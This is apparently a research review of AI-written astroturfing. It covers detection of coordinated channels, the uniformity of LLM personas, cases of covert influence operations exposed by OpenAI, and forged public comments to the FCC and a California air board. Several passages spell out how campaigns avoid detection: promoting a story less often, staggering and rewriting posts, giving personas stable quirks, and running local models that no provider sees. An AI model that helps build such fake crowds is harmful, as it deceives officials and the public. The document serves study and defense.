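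The formula shows why promoting a story less often works so well for avoiding detection. Suppose every campaign post matches its counterpart in each of the other campaign channels and nothing else matches. A channel that promotes the story in 4 of its 14 daily posts has a weight of 4 / 14 = 0.29 with each of the others, and its five strongest ties give it a score of about 1.4. A channel that promotes it in 1 of 11 posts scores only about 0.45. In a calm week in July, the median real channel in a comparison group scored 0.14, but a tenth of the group scored above 0.44. A quiet campaign therefore looks about as coordinated as the most similar real channels, and probably less so in practice, since not all its rewrites will match.

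A cut-off low enough to catch quiet campaigns also flags genuine channels. To find 80% of the quiet persona channels, the similar-meaning detector had to flag 16.6% of the real ones, or about four real channels for every fake one.

The detector's errors fell unevenly across political groups. It wrongly flagged 30% of the "alternative geopolitics" channels, 29% of those that compile open-source reports on the fighting and 27% of those aligned with Iran, compared with 16% of the pro-Russian channels, 2% of the Palestinian and Arab ones and none of the Israeli ones. The similar-wording detector had a different bias. During the war it flagged five of the eight Israeli channels (62.5%) and 8% of the Palestinian and Arab ones. With so few Israeli channels, the exact rates are only rough. Still, both detectors had their highest rates in groups whose members relay the same sources, and the choice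 of detector changed which side was flagged more.

The planted campaigns were simpler than those a determined operator might run. Their channels had only two weeks of history, and one model wrote all their posts. The results also concern broadcast channels that publish many times a day, while citizens who post occasionally leave far fewer matches to count.

### Are AI crowds too uniform?

If language models make the people they play too similar, a fake crowd might be recognisable even when its operator rewrites and staggers every message. Much of the evidence comes from survey research, where some researchers and companies now ask language models to answer questionnaires as if they were particular people. They can compare these answers with real ones, and several earlier studies found that the models' answers varied too little.

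In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, both 2025 models, the attributes of 14,000 real respondents to the European Social Survey, including their personal values. Each model then answered 15 attitude questions as each person would. The attributes explained 19% of the variation in the real people's answers. On the same scale, where 100% is the total variation among the real people, the attributes explained 62% for Gemini and 47% for GPT-5-mini. Two synthetic people with the same profile usually agree, while two real people often don't. Asking a model again made little difference, since the variation between runs was only 12% of the variation among real people that the attributes left unexplained.

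Suchecki and Florès also counted how many independent patterns lay behind the 15 answers, using a measure called the participation ratio:

(Σλ)² / Σλ²

Each λ is the amount of variation along one independent pattern of answers. The ratio would be 15 if all the questions varied equally and were uncorrelated, and 1 if a single attitude determined every answer. It was 9.7 for the real people, 5.0 for Gemini and 5.3 for GPT-5-mini.

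Newer models haven't clearly improved on this. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) compared three models' answers to American surveys with real people's answers. The models' opinions on unrelated subjects, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as people's, and political party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation. GPT-6.1-Sol, tested in October 2026, was the most extreme on every measure, and its spread of opinion within each party was only 41% of the human figure. However, it answered all of a persona's questions at once, while the other two models answered them separately, and this may have made its answers more consistent.

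An operator could try to hide the uniformity by making the model's answers more random, telling it that real people hold mixed views, or giving each persona a life story. Bang and colleagues found that these methods lowered the correlations mainly by adding noise. On one model, the personas became only 33–59% as consistent as real people who were questioned twice, ten days apart. An account that changed its mind that often would be suspicious for its inconsistency.

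Giving each persona stable quirks in advance worked better. Bang and colleagues assigned every persona a level of interest in politics, a set of values, and some subjects on which it disagreed with its party. They then measured how far the personas' pattern of correlations was from the human one. These personas scored 1.68 when they were nearly as consistent as real people, while ordinary personas pushed to a human level of consistency scored between 2.24 and 2.54. Two samples of real people differed by 1.10. A careful operator could therefore correct some of the uniformity, and the code is public.

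Even if fake crowds are unusually uniform, a defender may not be able to use that to spot them. The survey results compare opinions on many subjects, whereas a letter about one bill contains an opinion on one. An account with a long history shows more, but the result depends on which group it is compared with. Bang and colleagues draw on older research which found that most citizens form opinions issue by issue, while those who follow politics closely hold consistent sets of views. People who post about politics or write to officials probably follow politics more closely than most, so a crowd of predictable partisans might be real.

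Antonakaki and Ioannidis found a much larger difference in the text itself. For TeleTwin, they simulated 100 of the Telegram channels with an open model, Qwen2.5-72B, giving it each channel's description and eight of its real posts as style examples. For channels with no campaign among them, the median similar-meaning score was 0.14 in the real data and 6.1 in the simulation, about 40 times as high. When the researchers added campaigns to the simulated channels, similar meaning identified them barely better than chance, with AUCs between 0.57 and 0.61. To catch 80% of the campaign channels, it had to flag more than half of the others. The campaign channels also published more cover posts in the simulation than in the real data, which hid them a little, but most of the failure came from the high similarity among ordinary simulated channels.

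This is a problem for research that tests detectors inside simulated networks, because the innocent accounts there already look like a campaign. It is somewhat encouraging for telling real crowds from fake ones, since posts that one model writes from one set of news reports should stand out among posts that people write themselves. But Antonakaki and Ioannidis warn that the variety that makes campaigns stand out today may shrink as more people write or rewrite their posts with language models.

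Nobody has measured how far this convergence has gone on a real platform. The simulation is probably close to a worst case, because one model wrote every channel and all of them reacted to the same official sources. People who ask a chatbot to tidy up a post still choose their own subject and opinion. But convergence far below a factor of 40 could still matter, because quiet campaigns already hide among the most similar real channels.

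### Real movements also move together

Coordination detectors can flag genuine movements, because people in a movement also act together. Pacheco and colleagues searched tweets from the 2018 American midterm election for accounts that used the same sequence of hashtags on the same day. The largest group on one October day was 404 accounts, part of a larger network of 1,175, whose owners used Backfire Trump, an app that tweeted at President Trump on their behalf whenever somebody died from gun violence. They appear to have been real people who had signed up for a protest, and only the words came from the app. Applying the same method to images from the Hong Kong protests, Pacheco and colleagues found one group of accounts that supported the protesters and two that opposed them. They stress that their method identifies coordination but can't establish whether it is authentic or what it is for.

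Many other genuine groups post similar messages at the same time. Fans of a pop group agree on a hashtag and an hour so that it trends. A union sends its members a text to post before a vote. Breaking news can produce the same pattern without an organiser. In the Telegram data, one in ten forwards came within about two minutes of the original message, and on the first day of the Iran–Israel war the number of posts about the conflict was ten times the usual level. Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, attribute this kind of organic synchrony largely to emotional contagion and shared identity.

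Researchers try to account for similarity among genuine users by comparing a suspected campaign with a comparable crowd. Schoch and colleagues' stricter comparison group consists of people using the same hashtags at the same time, who are reacting to the same events. The shuffling method of Silva and colleagues adjusts for how active people are and how popular each item is, but not for their interests, so two birdwatchers who share the same obscure links would look suspicious. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that some of the overlap they find may reflect shared interests.

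Timing is another clue. Schoch and colleagues place grassroots movements between unrelated users and centrally directed campaigns. Members of a movement pick up messages from friends and adapt them, so similar posts spread as a cascade over hours or days. In a centrally directed campaign, staff receive one instruction and post at the same time. The researchers tested this on #allesindenArm, a German campaign in which people posted personal messages encouraging others to get vaccinated against COVID-19. It showed no more co-tweeting and co-retweeting than the random comparison groups. But its participants wrote their own messages, so the result doesn't show how a movement with a shared script would score. AI also lets an operator imitate a cascade by varying the posts and spreading them out, as the staggered campaigns on Telegram did.

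A crowd that forms around one event usually disperses afterwards, so researchers can also check whether the same accounts keep appearing together. Toya, Sugano and colleagues (2026) did this in *Attentional DoS* with 4.43 billion reposts on X, all linked to posts the platform had classified as Japanese. They studied accounts that undid a repost and then reposted the same message, which puts it back in followers' timelines. For each message, they measured how many of these accounts had also done this with at least 100 other messages, and how many had acted within a minute of one another more often than chance would predict. This separated groups of habitual amplifiers from one-off crowds. Most of the organised activity promoted posts in Chinese script, mainly commercial spam.

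Toya and colleagues had to look at what the posts were about to learn that. They write that behaviour alone can't distinguish between spam, promotion, political manipulation and an enthusiastic individual. Repeatedly turning up together is also weak evidence that a union or fan club is fake, because its members are supposed to do that.

Combining several clues should help, but weighting them brings its own problems. An earlier study, *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026), scored Telegram channels on how varied their vocabulary was, how bursty their posting was, how many phrases they shared with other channels and how similar their posts were in meaning. Rybar, a pro-Russian channel, ranked last in all six events studied, although its posts were very similar in meaning. Because it writes in Russian, it shared few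 phrases with the English-language channels. The data contained no known campaigns to check the ranking against, but a score that falls because a channel uses another language is a poor guide to its independence. *TeleTwin* avoids that mistake by comparing across languages.

Another difficulty is that a successful campaign persuades real people, who then repeat its message. In some versions of the Telegram simulation, ordinary channels could see the campaign's posts. These channels rarely forwarded the posts, but between 10 and 15 of them began to restate the campaign's story in their own words, and the detector flagged many of these as members. In a real network, such channels would belong to people who sincerely believed the story and acted independently of the operator. Antonakaki and Ioannidis conclude that separating a campaign from the people it has persuaded will take other evidence,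 such as the accounts' histories, how their place in the network changes over time and who influenced whom.

Platforms hold that kind of evidence, but a legislator's office doesn't. Most constituents write once, so the office has no reposts, few earlier messages to compare and no record of who was in touch with whom. Letters about the same bill also resemble one another in meaning, whoever wrote them. Staff can still notice identical text or thousands of letters arriving in the same hour, but an operator with a language model can remove those signs more easily than any others.

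## What have exposed covert operations on social media looked like?

Covert influence operations are campaigns to shape opinion whose operators hide their identity or purpose. Much of what outsiders know about them comes from case reports by platforms, AI companies and research groups. The table compares six operations. OpenAI exposed all but the first, after finding the operators among its ChatGPT users. It rated the reach of four of these operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (one platform, no wider spread) to 6.

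| Operation | Posed as | What AI did | Audience | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC Weekly (Russia, to 2023) | American news site with invented journalists | Chose and rewrote other outlets' articles | Tens of thousands repeated one false story | Investigation by the BBC and Clemson University |
| "Trolling Stone" (several countries, 2025) | Argentine news pages and their readers | Wrote articles, then comments on them | A few hundred followers per page; low Category 4 | ChatGPT use, page managers' locations |
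| Campaign against Sanae Takaichi (China, 2025) | Ordinary critics of a Japanese politician | Drew some cartoons, edited staff reports | Mostly single-digit views | Staff reports pasted into ChatGPT |
| "Tech and Tariffs" (China, 2025–26) | Ordinary X users | Wrote comments, drew cartoons | Category 1 | Prompts, accounts that reposted one another |
| International Burke Institute (Russia, 2025–26) | Expert institute in Israel | Wrote posts promoting it | 10,000–20,000 followers per Telegram channel; low Category 3 | Prompts, copied articles |
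| Social Research Center (Russia, 2026) | Research platform in Latin America | Wrote staff reports, faked leaked documents | Fact-checks and official denials; Category 5 | Staff reports written with ChatGPT |

Three of these operations faked a crowd, and the others faked an institution. A fake institution hides the sponsor just as well, and a fake crowd can cite it.

### What the operators used AI for

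The "Trolling Stone" operation came closest to textbook astroturfing. It defended Konstantin Rudnev, a Russian arrested in Argentina as an alleged cult leader. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), users in Pakistan, Armenia, Uruguay and elsewhere had ChatGPT write articles for Facebook pages that posed as Argentine news outlets. Other users in the network then generated comments, which a range of accounts posted under the articles. Most of the fake comments praised the operation's own articles, but some complained about Rolling Stone Argentina's coverage of Rudnev under the magazine's posts about music. The operators' instructions required each fake account to post 20 times a day.

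Users in the "Tech and Tariffs" campaign asked in Chinese for large batches of short, colloquial comments, mostly in English, on American tariffs and technology policy. They also asked for cartoons of President Trump that left out China and its leader. OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) quotes one user who called the campaign's accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform. OpenAI exposed the campaign alongside "Data Center Bandwagon", in which it found Chinese operators exploiting Americans' existing worries about data centres.

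AI had a smaller role in the two Russian fronts of 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how the International Burke Institute's promoters used ChatGPT to write social media posts and replies to real users of Substack, a newsletter platform. The institute's website, whose "sovereignty index" favoured Russia, held articles that OpenAI's models hadn't written. OpenAI checked 36 of them and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* that researchers listed by the institute say they have no affiliation with it.

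The Social Research Center, the subject of OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, went further by hiring real people. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reported that its Latin American staff did original research in good faith, apparently without knowing that they worked for Russians. Much of what the center published was their work. An AI-text detector would have found little in that work, and an identity check would have confirmed that the researchers existed, because only the sponsor was misrepresented.

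### A propaganda site before and after AI

Case reports rarely show what AI changed, because investigators seldom have a record of the operation before it used AI. For *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues had such a record of the website DC Weekly. They downloaded nearly everything the site had posted before the BBC and Clemson University, where most of them work, exposed its Russian ties in December 2023. They analyzed 22,889 articles from April to November that year, about 94 a day.

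Until 20 September 2023 the site copied stories word for word, mostly from the Russian state broadcaster RT and the hyperpartisan American site Gateway Pundit, and replaced the source's name with its own. After that the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched stories published elsewhere, now mainly by Fox News and Russian state media. One article from the first day of the change carried a notice that GPT-3 had generated it. Others contained leftover notes from the model, including a note that the tone was critical of American support for Ukraine. The operators also had the model score stories for importance, presumably to decide which to use.

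After the switch to AI, the site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its level in earlier, busier months. Wack and colleagues used those months as the baseline because output had dropped in the two months just before the switch. They can't rule out that something else changed, such as the number of staff. Copying articles was also cheap already, so the result is little evidence of how much AI saves an operation that used to pay writers. The site clearly gained original wording, so a reader who searched for a sentence no longer found the article it came from.

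Wack and colleagues also found that the content became broader. They used software to sort the text into 28 topics and measured how evenly each article was spread across them. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This score doesn't show how varied a whole site was, because a site could cover many subjects with articles on one subject each. The wider choice of sources is better evidence. AI could translate Russian reports and give mainstream ones the desired slant, so the operators no longer depended on outlets that already shared that slant. Coverage of guns and crime also increased, even after allowing for the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

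The researchers tested persuasion by showing 880 American adults ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period. Readers of both sets agreed with an article's main claim substantially more than people who hadn't read it. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Ratings of the site's credibility differed by about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The rewriting seems to have done little to reduce the site's persuasiveness or credibility, at least on this subject and with a model that is now very old. But the participants were paid to read, so the experiment can't show how many people would have come across the articles on their own.

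DC Weekly reached people with more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated its claim that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts. Wack and colleagues describe these stories as carefully crafted and the rest of the site, which was mostly AI-generated, as a backdrop that made them look like news.

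### How many people the campaigns reached

In May 2024, OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) reported that none of the five operations the company had just disrupted seemed to have gained a meaningfully larger audience by using its models. Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator, explained in an interview carried by Michigan Public (2024) that AI could produce and translate more content but couldn't put it in front of people in a credible way.

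An operation that OpenAI called "Fish Food" comes close to a natural experiment on how follower counts affect views. A user linked to the pro-Russian Rybar network generated seven tweets with one prompt, and six X accounts each posted one of them. The most viewed tweet got more than 150,000 views, from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least viewed got 57, from an account with 827. Six tweets are a small sample, and the texts weren't identical, but most of that gap surely comes from the difference in followers.

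Large staffs haven't solved the problem of low engagement either. The user who reported on the campaign against Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister, also recorded a broader Chinese effort that its staff called "cyber special operations". The user claimed that 300 operators worked on it in one province, and that one unit had made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of these, or under 0.3%, drew more than 300 shares or comments. The figures come from staff reports, whose writers had an incentive to make the work look successful.

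View counts can make an operation look more successful than it was. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a review by the analysis firm Graphika, describes Shadow Play, a network of at least 30 YouTube channels with AI voiceovers praising China. Its videos had 120 million views but few comments from real people. At the price mentioned earlier, €10 for 90,000 views, that many views would cost about €13,000, though this doesn't prove that anyone bought them.

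The campaigns that reached more people mostly did so by getting articles into real publications. "Trolling Stone" got some of its articles onto regional news sites in Argentina, while its Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions. Antoniuk describes an Iranian operation that placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets under the names of seven invented journalists. One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers, though follower counts don't measure how many people read the articles. The same operation's social media comments attracted little attention. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that OpenAI's investigators found this pattern across both the Russian and Iranian campaigns.

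The Social Research Center's operators spread fake leaked documents that prompted fact-checks and official denials. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reported that this was the first operation OpenAI had disrupted that the company placed in Category 5. Yet the highest-rated operation was among those that relied least on AI text, since in most cases OpenAI didn't see the operators using its models to create campaign content. They mainly used the models to write reports to a superior.

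Exposure can also give a failed campaign an audience. In August 2024, at least 437 bot accounts posted AI-written claims to have attended a political rally in Kirkland Lake, Canada. *August 3 Bot Activity on X Related to Rally in Kirkland Lake*, a report by the Canadian media research network CDMRN, found that hardly anyone saw the posts. Discussion about them, however, got several million views on X and millions more through news coverage.

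Some fake crowds can succeed by fooling a platform's moderation system without reaching the public, so the number of views is the wrong measure of their success. The Chinese staff reports describe provoking a dissident, Hui Bo, into arguments and then filing thousands of complaints about his posts. OpenAI couldn't confirm that anyone sent the complaints, but X had restricted his account when OpenAI looked in November 2025.

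### Apps that hand supporters their posts

The operations above relied mostly on invented people. In cyborg propaganda, real supporters post messages that a central system wrote for them. There is less evidence about its use. Its precursor was Act.IL, an app that until 2022 organised volunteers to amplify pro-Israel messages. Kunst and colleagues count it among the first such platforms that researchers documented.

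LogiVote, an Israeli company, sells an AI tool called Victory, which it promoted in a January 2026 presentation. The tool scans social media for posts hostile to a politician, then gives supporters, or "digital fighters", an AI-written comment to copy and paste in the politician's defence. These details come from an investigation by Rory White, a reporter at Canada's National Observer, summarised in The Catch's *How AI, Disinformation Distorts News and Politics*.

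Kunst and colleagues write that White's reporting confirmed that LogiVote has clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. White co-wrote their paper, so the two shouldn't count as separate confirmation. The client list shows that campaigns bought the service, but not how many supporters posted the comments or whether readers took them for spontaneous opinions. The claims about what the tool can do come from the company's marketing.

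The evidence on GoLaxy, a Chinese company, comes from leaked internal documents studied by researchers at Vanderbilt University and the Taiwanese group Doublethink Lab. The documents describe a "Smart Propaganda System" that collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles of political targets and generates content for them. This is closer to the forecast of AI swarms than to an app for supporters. According to Kunst and colleagues, the leaked files record campaigns against Hong Kong's protest movement in 2020 and Taiwan's election in 2024. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy concluded in November 2025 that the documents showed what such companies want to build, but said they had seen no compelling evidence of a campaign run that way.

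These two readings are compatible, because GoLaxy may have worked on both campaigns without using everything its documents describe. The Hong Kong campaign took place two years before ChatGPT, so it can't show what the system would do with current models.

### What gave the operations away

A model's maker can see prompts and outputs that outside investigators can't. OpenAI saw that the Burke Institute's promoters wrote their prompts in Russian and told ChatGPT to hide linguistic clues to their origin. It also searched the web for the exact sentences its models had produced, and so linked "Fish Food" to accounts with no declared connection to Rybar. Searching for known text works however natural a post sounds, because investigators don't have to judge its style.

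Routine office work exposed two of the six operations. In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan the campaign against Takaichi, and the model refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The report included a hashtag, which OpenAI found on X and two other sites. The Social Research Center's operators made a similar mistake. Schoch and colleagues attributed the copied posts in earlier campaigns to organisers being unable to monitor their staff, which may also be why organisers demand reports.

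Other mistakes were publicly visible. A page called "Trolling Stone" claimed an editorial address in Argentina, but Facebook listed its managers in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan. In "No Bell", a Russian-origin operation aimed at Africa, a page named Kenya Watchtower had previously been called Farmtown5. The same operation published articles by a "Dr Manuel Godsin", whose photograph also appeared on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg. Graphika found a Chinese network, Falsos Amigos, that republished stories from the state broadcaster CGTN on 11 websites and left CGTN's logo on some of the pictures.

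Reused accounts and websites linked campaigns to one another. An X account that attacked Takaichi had insulted a Chinese dissident and a human rights group ten months earlier. The "Tech and Tariffs" accounts interacted with others that falsely claimed ChatGPT had leaked their data, and accounts from both groups quoted the same stranger's tweet within hours. Coordination detectors collect the same kind of evidence, but here investigators already knew some members of the networks.

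A leak exposed GoLaxy, and a sales pitch exposed LogiVote. A company that sells covert influence has to describe it to customers, who may talk to reporters. OpenAI cites no payment records as evidence in its accounts of "Trolling Stone", the Burke Institute or the two Chinese campaigns. The only mention of money in the "Fish Food" prompts was a proposed budget of up to $600,000 a year for a project in Africa.

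Writing style was seldom the decisive clue. Flowery summaries full of emojis suggested that Falsos Amigos used a language model, but the logo identified the source. The Burke Institute's website called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition "the Svetofor coalition", using the word for "traffic light" in Russian and some other Slavic languages. This pointed to machine translation of a Slavic text, and so to the authors' background more than to AI. In "Trolling Stone" and "No Bell", operators removed the long dashes that many readers associate with chatbots, although this left a garbled sentence in one Ghanaian article. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy give style more weight, because the operations they studied often had poor grammar, broken text and watermarked AI portraits. Even so, they found that the websites and accounts spreading the material made the deception easy to spot.

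### The operations nobody caught

Sadek and Fulde-Hardy conclude that researchers' early fears about AI were largely overstated. Operations have become faster and larger, they write, but the content is still poor and few real people engage with it. OpenAI's two October 2026 cases support this conclusion, since the company observed that they closely resembled operations from before AI. But judgments of an operation's success can depend heavily on the measure used. Posts by CopyCop, a Russian network that set up more than 200 websites in 2025, received minimal engagement, yet the French agency that monitors foreign interference judged that the operation had achieved very high visibility.

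A bigger problem is that these conclusions rest only on detected operations. Suppose that 100 operations run in a year, 80 crude and 20 careful, and that investigators catch half of the crude ones and one in twenty of the careful ones. They would publish 40 crude cases and 1 careful case. Careful operations would make up 20% of the total but about 2% of the published record, and a reader would conclude that almost all operators are incompetent.

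How investigators find operations affects which ones they miss. OpenAI starts from its own users, so it can catch an operation whose posts nobody has read. Because its cases aren't limited to operations that became famous, their small audiences are more informative. But a ban cuts an operation short, and the Burke Institute's website was only about eighteen months old when OpenAI published its report. Operators can also move between companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an actor that OpenAI had disrupted in 2024 and that later used Anthropic's models. OpenAI made the connection only because Anthropic published its findings.

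When operators download a model and run it themselves, no company sees their prompts. The Chinese staff reports mention experiments with two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, though OpenAI couldn't confirm that the experiments took place. The material OpenAI found attacking Takaichi didn't appear to come from its own models. If the user had also polished the reports with a local model, OpenAI would probably have seen only the refused request for a plan.

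In *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential*, Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues (2026) looked for Chinese-language accounts that mostly posted the same texts as other accounts, using an archive of posts that X had classified as Japanese. They found 734,173, which published about 495 million posts between May 2024 and March 2026. The typical account was active for less than two days, and X had suspended 97% of them by the time of the study. Only 0.038% of the posts made political claims, and most of the rest were money-making offers, good wishes, everyday remarks and meaningless fragments.

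That is good evidence that most crude coordination there was commercial, though 0.038% is still about 188,000 political posts. It can't show how much political coordination was sophisticated. The method catches posts disguised with small changes, such as added emojis or links, but Ichikawa and colleagues acknowledge that it would miss campaigns that used AI to vary their wording. It also leaves out accounts that post mainly in Japanese, which a campaign aimed at Japanese voters would presumably use.

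A leak can expose an operation however good its posts are and whichever company's model it uses. The GoLaxy documents describe a more ambitious system than any of the six operations in the table used, as one would expect if investigators miss the careful operations. But a company's internal papers can also exaggerate its product, and one leak is not nearly enough to estimate how many such systems are running.

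## What happens when campaigns write to officials in the names of real people?

The operations in the previous section mostly used invented people and institutions. A letter to an official needs a name and an address in the right area, and the quickest way to get thousands of those is to use real people's. Only some campaigns ask permission first. The details look right either way, so an office can usually find out whether a letter is genuine only by asking its supposed author.

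### The net neutrality docket

Large-scale forgery predates language models. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites or charging companies more for faster delivery. It received more than 22 million public comments. In May 2021 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, concluded that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

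| Who sent them | Comments | Position | Names used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors for the broadband industry | More than 8.5 million | For repeal | Real people's, without consent |
| A 19-year-old college student in California | 7.7 million | Against repeal | Invented by software |
| Unknown | 1.6 million | Against repeal | Invented |

According to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021), Broadband for America, a coalition of internet providers and trade groups, paid $4.2 million for its share of the campaign. It hired six lead generators, companies that collect people's contact details for marketers, to attract real commenters with prizes such as gift cards. Instead, they made up comments and attached consumers' names to them. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, reported that contractors had copied names from existing lists, and that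 some came from a data breach. The contractors also faked records of people's consent, according to BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”*.

The campaign cost about 49 cents a comment, compared with about $3 for each piece of the insurers' mail that Bentsen mocked in 1985. At GPT-6 Luna's prices, a model could now write all 8.5 million comments as distinct 200-word letters for about $1,600, or $5,800 if it used hidden reasoning. Those figures don't include the price of a marketing list to supply the names.

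James's office found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, though the campaign's organisers largely ignored clear warning signs. As in the covert campaigns that Schoch and colleagues studied, the hired workers had a reason to cut corners, since copying a person's name takes much less effort than persuading them to take part. Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* reported that three of the contractors, Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media, agreed to pay $4.4 million. They had submitted 5.4 million of the comments, so they paid about 81 cents per comment.

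The forgeries came to light partly because the docket was public and anyone could look up their own name. BuzzFeed News published an investigation in 2019. The attorney general's office worked from the companies' internal documents, but its findings still came more than three years after the repeal.

It's doubtful that the fake comments changed the decision. The organisers wanted to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover", a phrase quoted by The Contrarian, an American political news site, which thinks the plan worked. But the commission had proposed the repeal before anybody commented, and agencies aren't supposed to count comments as votes. More of the fakes opposed repeal (9.3 million) than supported it (8.5 million).

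### Twenty thousand emails to an air board

An elected or appointed board that votes in public is more exposed to these campaigns. The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board considered two rules on gas furnaces and water heaters, which staff had spent nearly two years preparing. The rules would have set rising sales targets for electric appliances, reaching 90% of sales by 2036, and charged manufacturers a fee of $50 to $500 on each gas appliance, without banning gas appliances. The district estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths and save $25 billion in health costs between 2027 and 2053.

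Agenda items at the district usually draw fewer than ten comments. The proposed rules drew more than 20,000 emails in opposition, and the board rejected them 7 to 5.

The Los Angeles Times used public records requests to trace the emails to CiviClick, a commercial advocacy platform that recruits people to contact officials and helps write their messages. Government Technology republished the story as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. CiviClick advertised itself as the first and best "AI-powered" advocacy platform. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had contracted with it. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, the parent company of the gas utility SoCalGas, which publicly opposed the rules. Klink hasn't answered questions about who paid for the campaign or what it cost.

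Klink later took credit for the campaign in a sponsored article in the trade magazine Campaigns & Elections, where he said that CiviClick had guaranteed results and met its targets early in both rounds of outreach. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told the magazine that the company had contacted more than half a million people in the region from its "database of advocates". If so, about 4% of them sent a message, which is believable for a list of people chosen because they tend to respond and doesn't by itself suggest forgery. The senders would still be only about 0.1% of the district's residents, chosen because they were likely to agree.

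It is hard to establish how much the emails mattered, because both sides gain by calling them decisive. Klink was advertising his services when he said that the platform had made "the ultimate difference", and supporters of the rules have a reason to call the vote tainted. Insiders at the agency thought that the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. Two of the seven board members who opposed the rules would probably have had to change sides for them to pass, and the seven were under other pressure too. The local US attorney, a Trump appointee, had threatened to sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances. A federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings in 2023. Klink counted almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups among the rules' opponents. About 250 people joined the board's meeting in person or online, and many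 of them were worried about the cost of new appliances.

Takemura adds in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that SoCalGas and its allies had spread misleading information about the rules and encouraged mayors to oppose them. So some of the local governments on Klink's list may have been responding to the same campaign.

### What five replies can show

The volume of emails and the details of some of them made the district's staff suspicious. One thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his agency had written. Several came from a single CiviClick address under different people's names, which could indicate forgery but is also normal for a platform that sends mail on its users' behalf.

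Staff then asked 172 of the supposed senders whether they had written the messages or authorised someone else to write for them. Five replied. Two confirmed their messages and three knew nothing about them. The district decided that this wasn't enough to judge the whole batch.

Three of the five people who replied denied writing the emails sent in their names. A 95% confidence interval gives roughly the range of true shares that would not make this result a fluke. If 15% of all the senders would have denied writing, a random five would include three or more deniers only about 2.5% of the time. If 95% would have denied it, a random five would include three or fewer about 2.5% of the time. The replies therefore fit any share from about 15% to 95%, or about 2,900 to 18,900 of 20,000 emails.

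Even that range assumes that the five people who answered were a random sample of the senders, when they were the 3% who chose to reply. If all 167 people who didn't reply had really written, only 1.7% of the 172 emails were unauthorised. If none of them had, 98.8% were. Nobody knows whether the missing replies make the estimate of three in five too high or too low. Someone who learns that a stranger has used her name has a reason to complain, which would make it too high. But she might also take an unexpected message from an air district for a scam, or the address on file might not be hers, which would make it too low. Some denials could also be mistaken, since a person who tapped a link in a text message might not remember it as a letter to a regulator.

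Sending more emails would not have solved this, because the district would still have known just as little about the majority who did not reply. To estimate the share to within 5 percentage points, it would have needed about 385 replies, which at its response rate meant writing to about 13,000 people.

Thorough follow-up of a small sample would have worked much better. Suppose staff had picked 200 senders at random, then phoned, written and visited until 150 answered, and 90 of those denied writing. The share of unauthorised messages among the 200 would have been at least 45%, if everyone who never answered was genuine, and at most 70%, if none of them was. At half an hour per person and $20 an hour, the check would have cost about $2,000. CiviClick's own logs of who responded and when could also help, but the broadband contractors faked consent records, so any such log would be worth checking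 with the people it lists.

People overstated the evidence as they repeated it. A coalition of Californian local governments told legislators that "many" residents had been unaware of the emails, when the number was three. Senator Christopher Cabaldon, arguing for a bill described below, said that AI had generated at least 20,000 comments. The first report in the Los Angeles Times had suggested as much, but acknowledged that it wasn't clear how the campaign had used AI. Clevinger has since denied that his company used AI in this campaign, although he confirms that it offers clients AI tools to personalise messages. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, is highly skeptical of the denial. No published evidence settles whether the campaign used AI, but that matters less than whether the people named as senders had agreed.

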